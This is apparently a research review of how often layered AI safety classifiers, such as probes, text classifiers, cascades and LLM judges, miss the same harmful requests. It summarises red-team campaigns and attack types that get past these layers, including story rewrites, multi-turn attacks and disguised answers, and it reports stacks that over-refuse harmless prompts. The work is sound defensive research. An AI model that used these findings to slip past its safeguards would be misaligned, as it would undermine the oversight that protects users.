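In the experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, training k models on disjoint data used k times as many examples in total as training them on shared data. With two models, for example, they compared training both on the same 400 examples with giving each its own 400. A developer with 800 examples has a different choice, between training both models on all 800 and giving each its own 400. The comparison isolates the gain from separate data but doesn't measure the accuracy each model loses by training on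 only half of the pool. The result supports collecting a second pool of the same size, but it can't show that splitting one pool in half is worthwhile.

Bommasani and colleagues also calculated homogenization for racial groups in the census data, using each group's error rates instead of individual outcomes. The group figures stayed close to 1, while the individual figures were consistently higher. A safety developer could similarly overlook shared failures by comparing two filters' miss rates for each category of harm. If both miss 10% of fraud requests and 10% of self-harm requests, they might be missing the same requests or different ones.

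### Sharing the base model

In a second set of experiments, Bommasani and colleagues varied how much the models had in common with a pretrained base. They expected linear probes, which leave the base unchanged, to share the most failures, fully fine-tuned models to share fewer, and models trained from scratch to share the fewest.

For images, Bommasani and colleagues used photographs of celebrities and trained one model to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces. They compared probing CLIP, fine-tuning all of it, and training a network of the same design from random weights. The models trained from scratch failed together most, followed by the probes and then the fully fine-tuned models. They suggest that the networks trained from scratch learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs because they had seen nothing else, while CLIP's much larger training set kept the other models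 from doing so.

A shared base can therefore reduce shared failures if it stops models from learning the same faults from a narrow dataset. The labeled datasets used to train safety classifiers also have quirks. Fomin's probes, for example, learned to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. Training small classifiers from scratch to avoid a shared base could make each one rely more on such shortcuts.

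For text, the researchers adapted the language model RoBERTa to four tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news articles, sorting questions by topic and detecting hate speech. Linear probes had the most shared failure. Shared failure was about the same for full fine-tuning as for BitFit, a method that changes only 0.08% of the model's parameters, so the number of unchanged parameters is a poor measure of how much two models have in common.

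The text experiment is weaker evidence about a shared base because it included no models trained from scratch. The four tasks also used different texts, so the researchers could not count how often all the models failed on the same text. Instead, they grouped texts by whether they contained more male or more female words and compared error rates across the groups. Their census results show that comparing groups can miss much of the overlap in models' failures.

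In both experiments, linear probes shared more failures than fully fine-tuned models did. Similarly, Saxena and colleagues found that what they varied between copies mattered more when they left the base unchanged than when they fine-tuned all of it. Both results are reasons to be cautious about stacking several probes on one model's activations, even if each probe has its own labeled data.

Saxena and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data on a shared base but measured agreement instead of joint misses. Bommasani and colleagues measured shared failures but varied the training data only for models without a pretrained base. Neither study therefore shows how splitting the data affects joint misses when the classifiers in a stack share a base. A direct test would train pairs of classifiers for the same task from the same base. In some pairs, both classifiers would train on the whole data pool,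 and in others, each would train on a separate half. The test would then count the harmful items that both classifiers miss at a fixed false-alarm rate. Repeating it with a different base for each classifier in a pair would show how much the shared base contributes to joint misses.

### Makers, architecture and capability

Comparisons of finished language models give a rough idea of how much shared origins matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Helm, a benchmark collection from Stanford. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

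That figure is hard to apply to safety classifiers because when two yes-or-no classifiers are both wrong about an item, they always give the same wrong answer. A more useful figure from the same study is how often both models give the same wrong answer to questions that at least one gets wrong. This second figure falls when one model is right where the other is wrong. The table gives estimates from the study's regressions.

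| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 24% | 24% |
| Same company | 32% | 27% |
| Same architecture | 32% | Not included |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 26% | 32% |

Each of the last three rows changes one feature of the pair in the first row. Sharing a company or an architecture mattered more on Hugging Face, and high accuracy mattered more on Helm. Two models share an architecture if their networks have the same general design, even if they don't share weights. Some models in the same architecture group are modified copies of one base, while others were trained separately, so the architecture estimate combines both cases and may understate the effect of a shared base.

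That effect can be strong in individual pairs. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B adds image input to a text-only Llama model. When it and Llama 3.1 70B were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 have no publicly stated connection, but when both were wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. They were wrong together on about 22% of all questions, roughly Palmyra's total error rate, so text-unicorn was wrong on nearly every question that Palmyra got wrong. A developer who bought classifiers from two different vendors could likewise find that they make many of the same errors.

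Errors also become more alike as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Their measure adjusts for the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone. For yes-or-no decisions without probabilities, it reduces to

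(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

and it equals the ordinary error correlation if both models have the same error rate. The more accurate groups had higher similarity. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models that had been tuned to follow instructions.

A stack of two layers can miss fewer harmful items even when the layers' misses become more correlated. If each layer misses 10% of harmful items and the correlation between their misses is 0.3, both layers miss the same 3.7% of harmful items. If better base models cut each layer's miss rate to 5% but raise the correlation to 0.5, the joint miss rate falls to 2.6%, even though the second layer catches a smaller share of the first layer's misses.

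Separately built systems often failed on the same inputs even before large language models became common. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial classifiers for text, speech and images between 2020 and 2022. On one set of shopping reviews, three companies' services misjudged 7.8%, 9.5% and 12.2% of the reviews, and all three misjudged 3.9%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misjudged only about 0.09%. Some of this overlap could come from mislabeled reviews in the test data, which accurate classifiers would all appear to misjudge.

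Improving one service seldom fixed these shared failures. When Amazon's service improved on a set of restaurant reviews, none of its 303 newly correct answers were on reviews that both competitors had misjudged. Across all the improvements in the study, about 10% of the corrected items were ones that both other services had missed, although such items made up 27% of those that could have been corrected.

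### Lower correlation with similar joint errors

More recent studies also find higher correlations within model families, although their measures differ. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The error correlation averaged 0.67 between models from the same family and 0.53 between models from different families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models together were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

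*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate how much the models share mistakes. The study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so an event that nobody could have predicted gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. Some models may also have seen the answers in training.

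Knowing whether two models belong to the same family only roughly predicts whether they will make the same errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared models by compressing their answers to the same open-ended prompts. Answers that share patterns compress better together than separately, and the researchers removed the effects of length and the mix of characters. Among 38 models, pairs that were less similar by this measure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for capability and similarity of meaning. A classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" would produce too little text for this method.

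*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) is the closest of these studies to a two-layer filter. The researchers had pairs of models judge the same statements and counted how often both accepted a false one, which corresponds to a joint miss. They tested 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They read the models' judgments from their written answers and from two kinds of linear probe on their activations.

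| Probe type | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both accept a false claim, same family | Both accept a false claim, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation for both kinds of probe but hardly changed the rate of joint errors. With logistic probes, that rate was slightly higher across families. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered much more than whether they came from one family. Probes produced fewer joint errors than written answers (9.1% compared with 13.3%), but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were slightly more correlated than those of written answers (0.28 compared with 0.25).

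A small loss of accuracy can cancel such a reduction in correlation. Suppose two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models then accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, reduces this overlap to 8.2%. If the replacement instead accepts 26% of false claims, with the correlation still at 0.26, the overlap is 9.8% again.

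Models in these families may not share a base, since a company may pretrain each size separately, and judging facts is different from judging harm. But the same calculation applies to two safety classifiers fine-tuned from one base on separate data.

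## Experiments that gain diversity without dividing the data

A developer can also make safety classifiers fail on different inputs by training each one on the whole pool, so that none loses examples, and varying something else. The classifiers could differ in what they read, their base model or their training method. Any fall in the error correlation lowers the joint miss rate, unless the change makes one classifier less accurate.

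### A probe beside a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tried this with classifiers that detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paired a text classifier with a linear probe and trained both on data from the same synthetic pipeline. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it protects, as that model writes its answer. At each token, which is a word or part of a word, it computes

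probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations from all the network's internal layers, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the usual training in two ways. They averaged the probe's score, w · a + b, over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not set off the probe. They also counted errors mainly at the tokens the probe scored highest. Each training label covers a whole conversation, and a harmful answer often has a harmless opening, so ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. The probe did best with both changes and worst with neither.

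The test used about 7,000 conversations in which people tried to extract weapons information. The training data included no conversations from these attackers. The researchers set each system's threshold to flag 0.1% of the ordinary conversations in WildChat. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone. The probe did better than a very small text classifier and almost as well as a classifier three times that size, which the team had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

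Averaging the raw scores of the probe and the larger text classifier did substantially better than using either alone. Averaging the scores of the two text classifiers helped only modestly, although that pair needs more computation.

The probe and the larger text classifier also had a lower rank correlation than the two text classifiers did. Rank correlation compares how two classifiers order the same attacks from least to most suspicious, and equals 1 if the orders match exactly. Cunningham and colleagues plot the correlations and the other attack success rates without stating exact values. Rank correlation differs from error correlation, because two classifiers can order most attacks differently and still give their lowest scores to the same few, which are the ones that get through.

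Part of the probe's advantage may come from its own accuracy rather than its difference from the Haiku classifier, since it replaced the very small text classifier, which was weaker. The probe also uses a different base model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the pair mixes base models as well as inputs. Pairing the Haiku classifier with a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 would help separate these effects. The researchers had such a classifier and used it to label the probe's training data, but they did not report results for any pair that included it. They also chose each pair's averaging weights using the test attacks, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe pair.

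The paper estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter text classifier. The probe also required no extra human labels. Its main weakness in accuracy was that it flagged more harmless science questions than the text classifiers did.

The probe trained on only about a quarter of the conversations, and more data did not improve it. This suggests dividing a pool unevenly, with one quarter for the probe and the rest for the text classifier. Only the text classifier would then lose any accuracy, and probably not much. Cunningham and colleagues did not test this.

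Other probes have had mixed results. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three public safety datasets for probes on Llama-3.1-8B, each with 12.6 million parameters. On Aegis 2.0, the dataset with the 84% score, LR-Guard scored 88% after fine-tuning from a model of the same family and size. Anthropic argues that attackers will find internal activations much harder to manipulate than a model's output, but Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a probe that caught 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts and none of 300 prompts designed to get past the defenses.

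### Cascades

A cascade runs a classifier that needs little computation on everything, and one that needs more only on what looks suspicious. In Anthropic's production version, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the text classifier's. In the earlier test on 7,000 conversations, a cascade of this kind could stop more attacks than the text classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computation.

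The table compares four systems that Anthropic built one after another and paid people to attack. A serious attack is a single method that got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computation | Serious attacks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
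| One text classifier reading both sides | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the last system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the company's original classifiers.

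The evidence that the last system resists attacks better is much weaker. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none almost half the time. Anthropic also changed some of the target questions and the rewards between campaigns.

A cascade saves computation by giving up part of the any-flag rule's protection. Under that rule, the second layer checks everything the first one passes. In a cascade, the second layer never sees a harmful item that the first scores as clearly harmless, so

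cascade's miss rate = share never escalated + share escalated but still allowed

The first classifier therefore has to escalate generously. It can do so without annoying many users, because escalating an item does not block it.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Google for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system allows a prompt if a probe's score falls below a lower threshold and treats it as an attack if the score is above an upper threshold. If the score falls between the two, a Gemini model classifies the prompt by following a written instruction.

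The researchers measured a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Referring about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. Beyond the best setting, referring more prompts raised the error, so Flash was not better than the probe on every prompt. But the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, and the researchers obtained these results by varying the thresholds on the test data.

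The next table shows how the probe and Flash did separately.

| Prompts | Error counted | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Misses | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Misses | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Misses | 20.7% | 42.5% |
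| Harmless questions about security | False alarms | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| All test sets, weighted | Both | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The probe does better than Flash on some attacks and worse on others, which is favorable under Littlewood and Miller's theory, but their misses may still not be independent. If the five kinds of attack were equally common, Flash would miss 11.5% and the probe 16.5%, so independent misses would give a joint miss rate of 1.9%. But both do worst on stories and on attacks spread over several turns, so even if their misses were independent within each kind of attack, the joint miss rate would be 2.7%.

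The two classifiers share a base model, because the probe reads Flash's activations, but they do not share training labels. Flash follows a written instruction and was not trained on the probe's labeled examples, so a labeling mistake in those examples would affect only the probe.

### Classifiers that read different text

Separate input and output classifiers are a simple way to give two layers different inputs. They force an attacker to disguise both the question and the answer, which can make the answer less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this kind to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

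However, each of Anthropic's separate classifiers lacked context, and attackers exploited this. They found serious attacks about twice as often against the pair as against the newer single classifier, which reads both sides. Four of the 13 attacks on the pair worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. One attack on the single classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. Chance could explain much of the difference in rates, because attackers found only two serious attacks on the single classifier.

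Restricting a layer's input can therefore lower its accuracy, just as restricting its training examples can. A probe largely avoids this loss because the activations it uses reflect the whole conversation so far. Anthropic's single text classifier also avoids it, but uses 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

### Different base models

Using a second base model requires no new labels, but it does require running another full-sized network. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroGuard*, tested how much using different base models helps when classifiers vote. They asked six open models from different makers, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, the same question about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. They then took a majority vote within each of the 20 possible committees of three. For comparison, they used three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose verdicts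 could differ only through randomness in generation.

The committees judged answers from five chatbots to 5,000 prompts. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, supplied the correct labels. The table gives the median across the 20 mixed committees. The last column estimates their miss rate at the identical committee's false-alarm rate, again assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Chatbot | Identical: misses | Identical: false alarms | Mixed: misses | Mixed: false alarms | Mixed: misses at equal false alarms |
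|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 50% | 5.4% | 56% | 3.5% | 48% |
| GLM-4-32B | 49% | 6.4% | 59% | 4.7% | 53% |
| phi-4 | 69% | 3.2% | 78% | 2.9% | 77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% | 4.8% | 51% | 10.8% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 4.8% | 32% | 12.9% | 52% |

For every chatbot, the mixed committees either missed more and raised fewer false alarms, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues emphasize that mixing improved precision on the two GLM chatbots, but precision often rises when a classifier flags less. At equal false-alarm rates, the mixed committees look better for two chatbots and worse for three. This estimate is rough because the medians for misses and false alarms may not come from the same committee.

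The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of diversity alone, because the six models differed widely in individual accuracy. A typical mixed committee differed from the Llama committee in the accuracy of its judges as well as in their diversity. Also testing three copies of each of the other five models would have made the baselines fairer.

One example does show the benefit of a second base model. A chatbot had written a story in which girls humiliate a boy, and the reference model labeled it harmful. All three copies of Llama missed it, and so did the single Llama judge in a mixed committee, but Qwen3-8B and a Gemma model outvoted it. Under the any-flag rule, a flag from either of those two would have been enough. But that rule would also block all answers that only one judge flags, and Chen and colleagues found that these were much less likely to be harmful than answers that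 two judges flagged.

### Different training methods

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, made a cleaner comparison using image classifiers. They collected 82 models and, for their main tests, kept only those with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet. They then paired a standard network, ResNet-50, with models that differed from it in increasingly fundamental ways, and counted the images that only one model in each pair classified correctly. If the two models' accuracies are fixed, a higher count means that there are fewer images both get wrong.

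The count was lowest for copies that differed only in their random starting weights. It rose for models with different training settings, then different architectures, then different training objectives on the same images, and was highest for models trained on other large datasets. ResNet-50 scored 76.5%, and ALIGN, which learned from images and their captions, scored 75.5%. Together they reached 83.4%. Their individual scores were similar, so most of that gain must come from their differences.

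Changing the training objective made models' errors differ more than changing the architecture did, without any new data. But only two of the 82 models differed in this way, and errors differed most between models trained on separate data. Models trained on different data also had different strengths. For example, one caption-trained model did better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. Models that differed only in architecture showed no such pattern.

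Adding ALIGN, a weaker model, raised one model's accuracy from 80.9% to 84.9% but another's only from 82.9% to 83.2%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined models by averaging their outputs, which gives the more confident model more influence. An any-flag stack flags an input whenever any one classifier does, so a weak classifier's false alarm counts even if its confidence is low.

Some evidence also comes from language models. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP at PsyDefDetect*, fine-tuned models to sort statements from emotional-support conversations by the type of psychological defense they show. They trained some models to write out the label, and for others they fitted a linear classifier to the activations of a fine-tuned network.

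A committee of models that all generated their labels as text scored an F1 of 0.373. Replacing some of them with linear classifiers on the same base model, Ministral-8B, raised this to 0.391. The gain could have come from the linear classifiers being stronger individually, since they scored 0.342 alone in cross-validation, compared with 0.321 for the models they replaced. But a committee that included linear classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.392, even though those classifiers scored only 0.312 alone. Adding a third group on another base model raised the best committee's score to 0.420. The test set had only 472 statements, so differences of 0.02 could easily be noise.

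### Penalizing agreement during training

Negative correlation learning trains the members of an ensemble together and rewards them for making different errors. The members can all use the same examples. In its general form, the training loss is

loss = average loss of the members − λ × diversity

where λ sets how much diversity counts. For squared error, diversity is the ambiguity that Krogh and Vedelsby defined. With λ = 0, the members train independently. With λ = 1, the right-hand side equals the ensemble's own loss, so training directly optimizes the combined prediction. Researchers call this joint training.

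Training ensemble members jointly to optimize their combined prediction works badly. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, compared joint and independent training on ImageNet for eight network designs, with 3 to 10 members per ensemble. Independent training was more accurate in every comparison, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy with independent training and 62.7% with joint training.

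Their explanation is that the networks can raise their measured diversity without learning anything different. Suppose two classifiers both give a harmless prompt a score of 0.4. If one classifier's scores rise by 0.3 and the other's fall by 0.3, the average is still 0.4, but the ambiguity rises from zero to 0.09. Joint training doesn't prevent such shifts, because they leave the ensemble's loss unchanged. Jeffares and colleagues found that the shifts cancel less well on new inputs, so the ensemble does worse there.

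In an any-flag stack, the same shifts would be harmful even if they canceled perfectly. With a threshold of 0.5, one classifier would score the harmless prompt 0.7 and block it. The stack would block more harmful and harmless prompts alike, which a developer could achieve more simply by lowering a threshold. A penalty suited to this rule would have to reduce the number of harmful prompts that both classifiers miss without adding false alarms. With such a penalty, replacing one classifier could also mean retraining the other.

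### Training the second layer on the first layer's misses

Boosting trains models one after another, so that each new model concentrates on the errors of the earlier ones. For an any-flag stack, a developer could train one layer on the whole pool, find the harmful examples it misses, and give those extra weight when training the second layer.

This directly targets the joint miss rate, and the second layer can help even if it is worse overall. In the earlier example, 90% of harmful prompts were plain and 10% were veiled. Two similar layers each missed 5% of plain prompts and 55% of veiled ones, so their joint miss rate was 3.25%. Suppose extra weight on veiled prompts produces a second layer that misses 30% of them but 10% of plain ones. Its own miss rate rises from 10% to 12%, but the joint miss rate falls to 2.1% if the layers' misses are independent within each type of prompt and the false-alarm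 rate stays the same.

Holding the false-alarm rate fixed may be difficult. The first layer tends to miss harmful prompts that resemble harmless ones, so a second layer that learns to catch them may also flag more harmless prompts. To learn the distinction, the second layer needs harmless examples that are similarly hard to classify.

The developer also has to look for the first layer's misses on examples it did not train on. One way is to train temporary copies on parts of the pool and use each to check the rest, much as the Qwen team did to correct labels. This requires extra training, but the final layers can still use every example. For rare harms, the method yields few misses to learn from. On the earlier illustrative curve, a classifier trained on 200 examples misses about a quarter of cases, which would leave only about 50.

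Mislabeled examples also accumulate among the apparent misses. Suppose 5% of 10,000 examples labeled harmful are really harmless. If the first layer correctly lets all 500 through and misses 10% of the 9,500 harmful ones, then the 1,450 apparent misses include 500 labeling mistakes, about a third of the total. Someone would have to recheck the apparent misses before the second layer was trained on them.

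Neither Anthropic nor Google trained its second classifier this way. Cunningham and colleagues used their standard training data for both text classifiers in their cascade, and Google's second classifier follows a written instruction. A cascade's second stage is also a poor place to correct the first stage's misses, because it never receives them. A classifier meant to catch those misses would have to check the traffic that the first one allows, which takes much more computation.

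### Mistakes in the labels themselves

None of these methods can correct a mistake that runs through all the labels, and neither can a random split. Even boosting does not help, because the first layer's answer matches the wrong label and so does not count as a miss.

Even a small mistake of this kind can outweigh the benefit of diversity. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful prompts, and both miss every prompt of one type that makes up 3% of all harmful prompts. If their other misses were independent, both layers would miss about 3.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 1% if all their misses were independent.

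Some gaps in the training data can be overcome by changing the probe's design. Google's training data for its main probes contained cyberattacks but no very long prompts. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A probe that used the highest average from any short stretch missed only 3%. The new design worked because the training data included similar attacks and only the surrounding text was different. If the training data had contained no cyberattacks, changing how the probe combines its scores would not have enabled it to detect them.

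To catch errors in the shared labels, at least one layer needs another source of judgment, such as separately collected data, a general-purpose model following a written policy, or hand-written rules. The developer's test set also needs labels from another source. If its labels contain the same mistake as the training labels, the test will mark both layers correct when they allow harmful requests that were mislabeled as safe.

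## Joint failures measured in assembled safeguard stacks

Three studies from 2026 measured how often the safeguards in a stack fail together. None divided training data between layers at random, so they are only indirect evidence on whether dividing it helps. They do show how much real layers' misses overlap and how easily that overlap is misread.

### Same request, same prompt or whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training. Two were filters on the prompt's surface text, one for improbable wording and one for odd fragments. Two were linear probes on the model's activations, and one was an 8-billion-parameter guard model. The other two changed how the model ran. One added an instruction that primed it to refuse, and the other, an aggregator, ran several altered copies of each prompt and took a vote. Only the two probes shared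 training data.

"Failing together" can mean three different things for such a stack:

- **The same requests are vulnerable.** An attacker works on each safeguard separately, and the researchers compare which harmful requests got past each one.
- **The same prompt gets through.** Both safeguards judge identical text, and the researchers count the prompts that both miss.
- **The whole stack fails.** The attacker works on the assembled system.

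An attacker might get a forbidden question past one layer with one wording and past another layer with a different wording. Both layers are then vulnerable to the question, but each might catch the prompt that got past the other. The joint-miss formula therefore doesn't apply to results from separate attacks.

### Repeat attacks as a baseline

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard on 100 harmful requests, using an automated attacker that adapts to each safeguard. The correlation between two safeguards' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs that didn't include the guard model, which suggests a large shared weakness.

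They then ran the same attack several times on Vicuna with no safeguard. Successes in any two of these runs had an average correlation of 0.62, which served as the baseline. Five pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates averaged to get it ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. When a person relabeled the doubtful cases, no pair exceeded the baseline. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so any two attacks tend to succeed on the same requests, regardless of the safeguards.

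The two probes had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.646. This would be expected if shared training data made their failures more alike, but 0.646 is too close to 0.62 to count as evidence. The probes also read the same network, which could also make their failures more alike.

The guard model's correlations with the other layers were much lower, between 0.01 and 0.11, but this doesn't mean its failures were independent of theirs. The attacker got only 3% of requests past the guard model but 72% past the filter for improbable wording. With rates that far apart, the correlation can't exceed about 0.11. The researchers measured 0.11 for this pair, so almost every request that got past the guard model also got past the filter.

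A high correlation can be equally misleading. When the researchers gave every layer the same 800 attack prompts, the wording filter and one of the probes had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any of the prompts. Four of the seven layers let through at least 96% of the prompts, while the guard model blocked 786 of the 800.

### Attacking the whole stack

The failure rate of the assembled stack matters most to a developer. The table compares it with a rate predicted from attacks on each layer separately, where a request counts as a predicted failure only if the attacker got it past every layer individually.

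| Stack | Best layer alone | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| The two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| The two surface filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |

Six layers together let through a share of requests only about 7 percentage points lower than the best layer did alone. If their failures had been independent, they would have let through about 14% of requests. The pairs of layers did no better than the stronger layer in each pair.

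Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that predictions from separate measurements overstate how well a stack protects, and they attribute the gap to interactions between layers. Random variation in whether an attack succeeds could explain much of it. An attack on the undefended model succeeded on about 74% of requests, and two attacks whose outcomes had a correlation of 0.62 would both succeed on only 67%. The same method would therefore predict a 7-point improvement from two safeguards that do nothing, which is about the size of the gap for the pairs in the table.

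The results for harmless prompts are better evidence of interaction because no attack was involved. The stack refused 83 of 100, compared with a predicted 60, and no layer refused any of the extra 23 by itself. In combination with the rest of the stack, the priming instruction and the aggregator led to refusals that neither caused alone. On a second set of harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them needlessly, the stack refused 398 of 400.

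These results are specific to one attack and one model. With a second kind of attack, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts, the share of requests that got past the guard model rose from 3% to 19%. In a repeat of the study on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily, the seven-layer stack stopped all 300 attacks but also refused all 500 harmless prompts. Even without safeguards, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests, too few to estimate the correlations reliably. In general, joint failures are harder to measure when the layers are better, because there are fewer failures to compare.

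### A rule layer and four judges

Yang studied five layers that check an AI agent's actions, such as commands that could delete a database or expose a password. The test used 1,119 labeled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One layer was a list of 174 hand-written text patterns. The other four used general-purpose language models, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, as judges. The test did not include an attacker who adapted to the layers.

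The Claude judges included the pair mentioned earlier, which each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. The pair jointly missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rule layer was slightly worse on its own, missing 13.4%, but it and one of those judges jointly missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independence. Of the actions that judge missed, the other judge caught about half and the rule layer caught 88%.

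There are two reasons to treat this result carefully, although it is plausible given how differently a list of patterns and a language model work. First, the rules had an advantage on most of the test because their developers had tuned them on 300 of the actions and added rules after seeing failures among another 630. On the remaining 189, which mostly concerned cloud systems, the rule layer missed 53% of the dangerous actions. There were too few dangerous actions in that group to tell whether the rule layer's misses overlapped less with the judges' misses than the judges' misses did with each other. Second, the rule layer did not pass Yang's formal test of independence with any judge. The data are consistent with independent misses but also with a moderate correlation.

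The layers could also return "review", which passes an action to a human. This counts as a catch only if a human is there to check, so Yang reports every result both ways. The choice matters most for GPT-5.5, which returned "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if reviews count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The figures above count reviews as catches.

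### Counting equivalent layers

To compare stacks, Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's average miss rate, that would miss as much as the stack does:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, or √(p₁p₂) for two layers. For the two judges, ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. For the rule layer and one judge, the ratio is 2.06.

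If reviews count as misses, each pair of judges amounts to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer paired with any one judge amounts to 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different makers hardly helped. Yang tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, and its pairs with the other four amounted to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as a pair of Claude judges.

A stack can score above 1 even when its second layer adds nothing. If one layer misses 5% of harmful items, another misses 20%, and the second catches nothing that the first misses, the joint miss rate is 5% and g is 10%, so the formula gives 1.3 layers. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value for each stack next to the measured one. For the judge pairs, that minimum was between 1.02 and 1.17.

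The count also doesn't measure how good the layers are. A judge that misses 10% and an independent filter that misses 52% count as two full layers, but they jointly miss 5.2%, the same as the two overlapping judges. A developer who divides training data to make layers more independent could raise this count without reducing the joint miss rate.

### Which layer to add next

A layer's miss rate on its own was a poor guide to what it added to a stack. Together, the three Claude judges missed 26 dangerous actions if reviews count as catches, and 32 if they don't. The table shows how many of these each possible fourth layer would have caught.

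| Layer added | Misses alone, reviews as catches | Caught, of 26 | Misses alone, reviews as misses | Caught, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4% | 21 | 9.8% | 13 |
| Rule layer | 13.4% | 22 | 13.9% | 28 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud-security rules | 10.0% | 22 | 11.1% | 28 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 | 85.7% | 2 |

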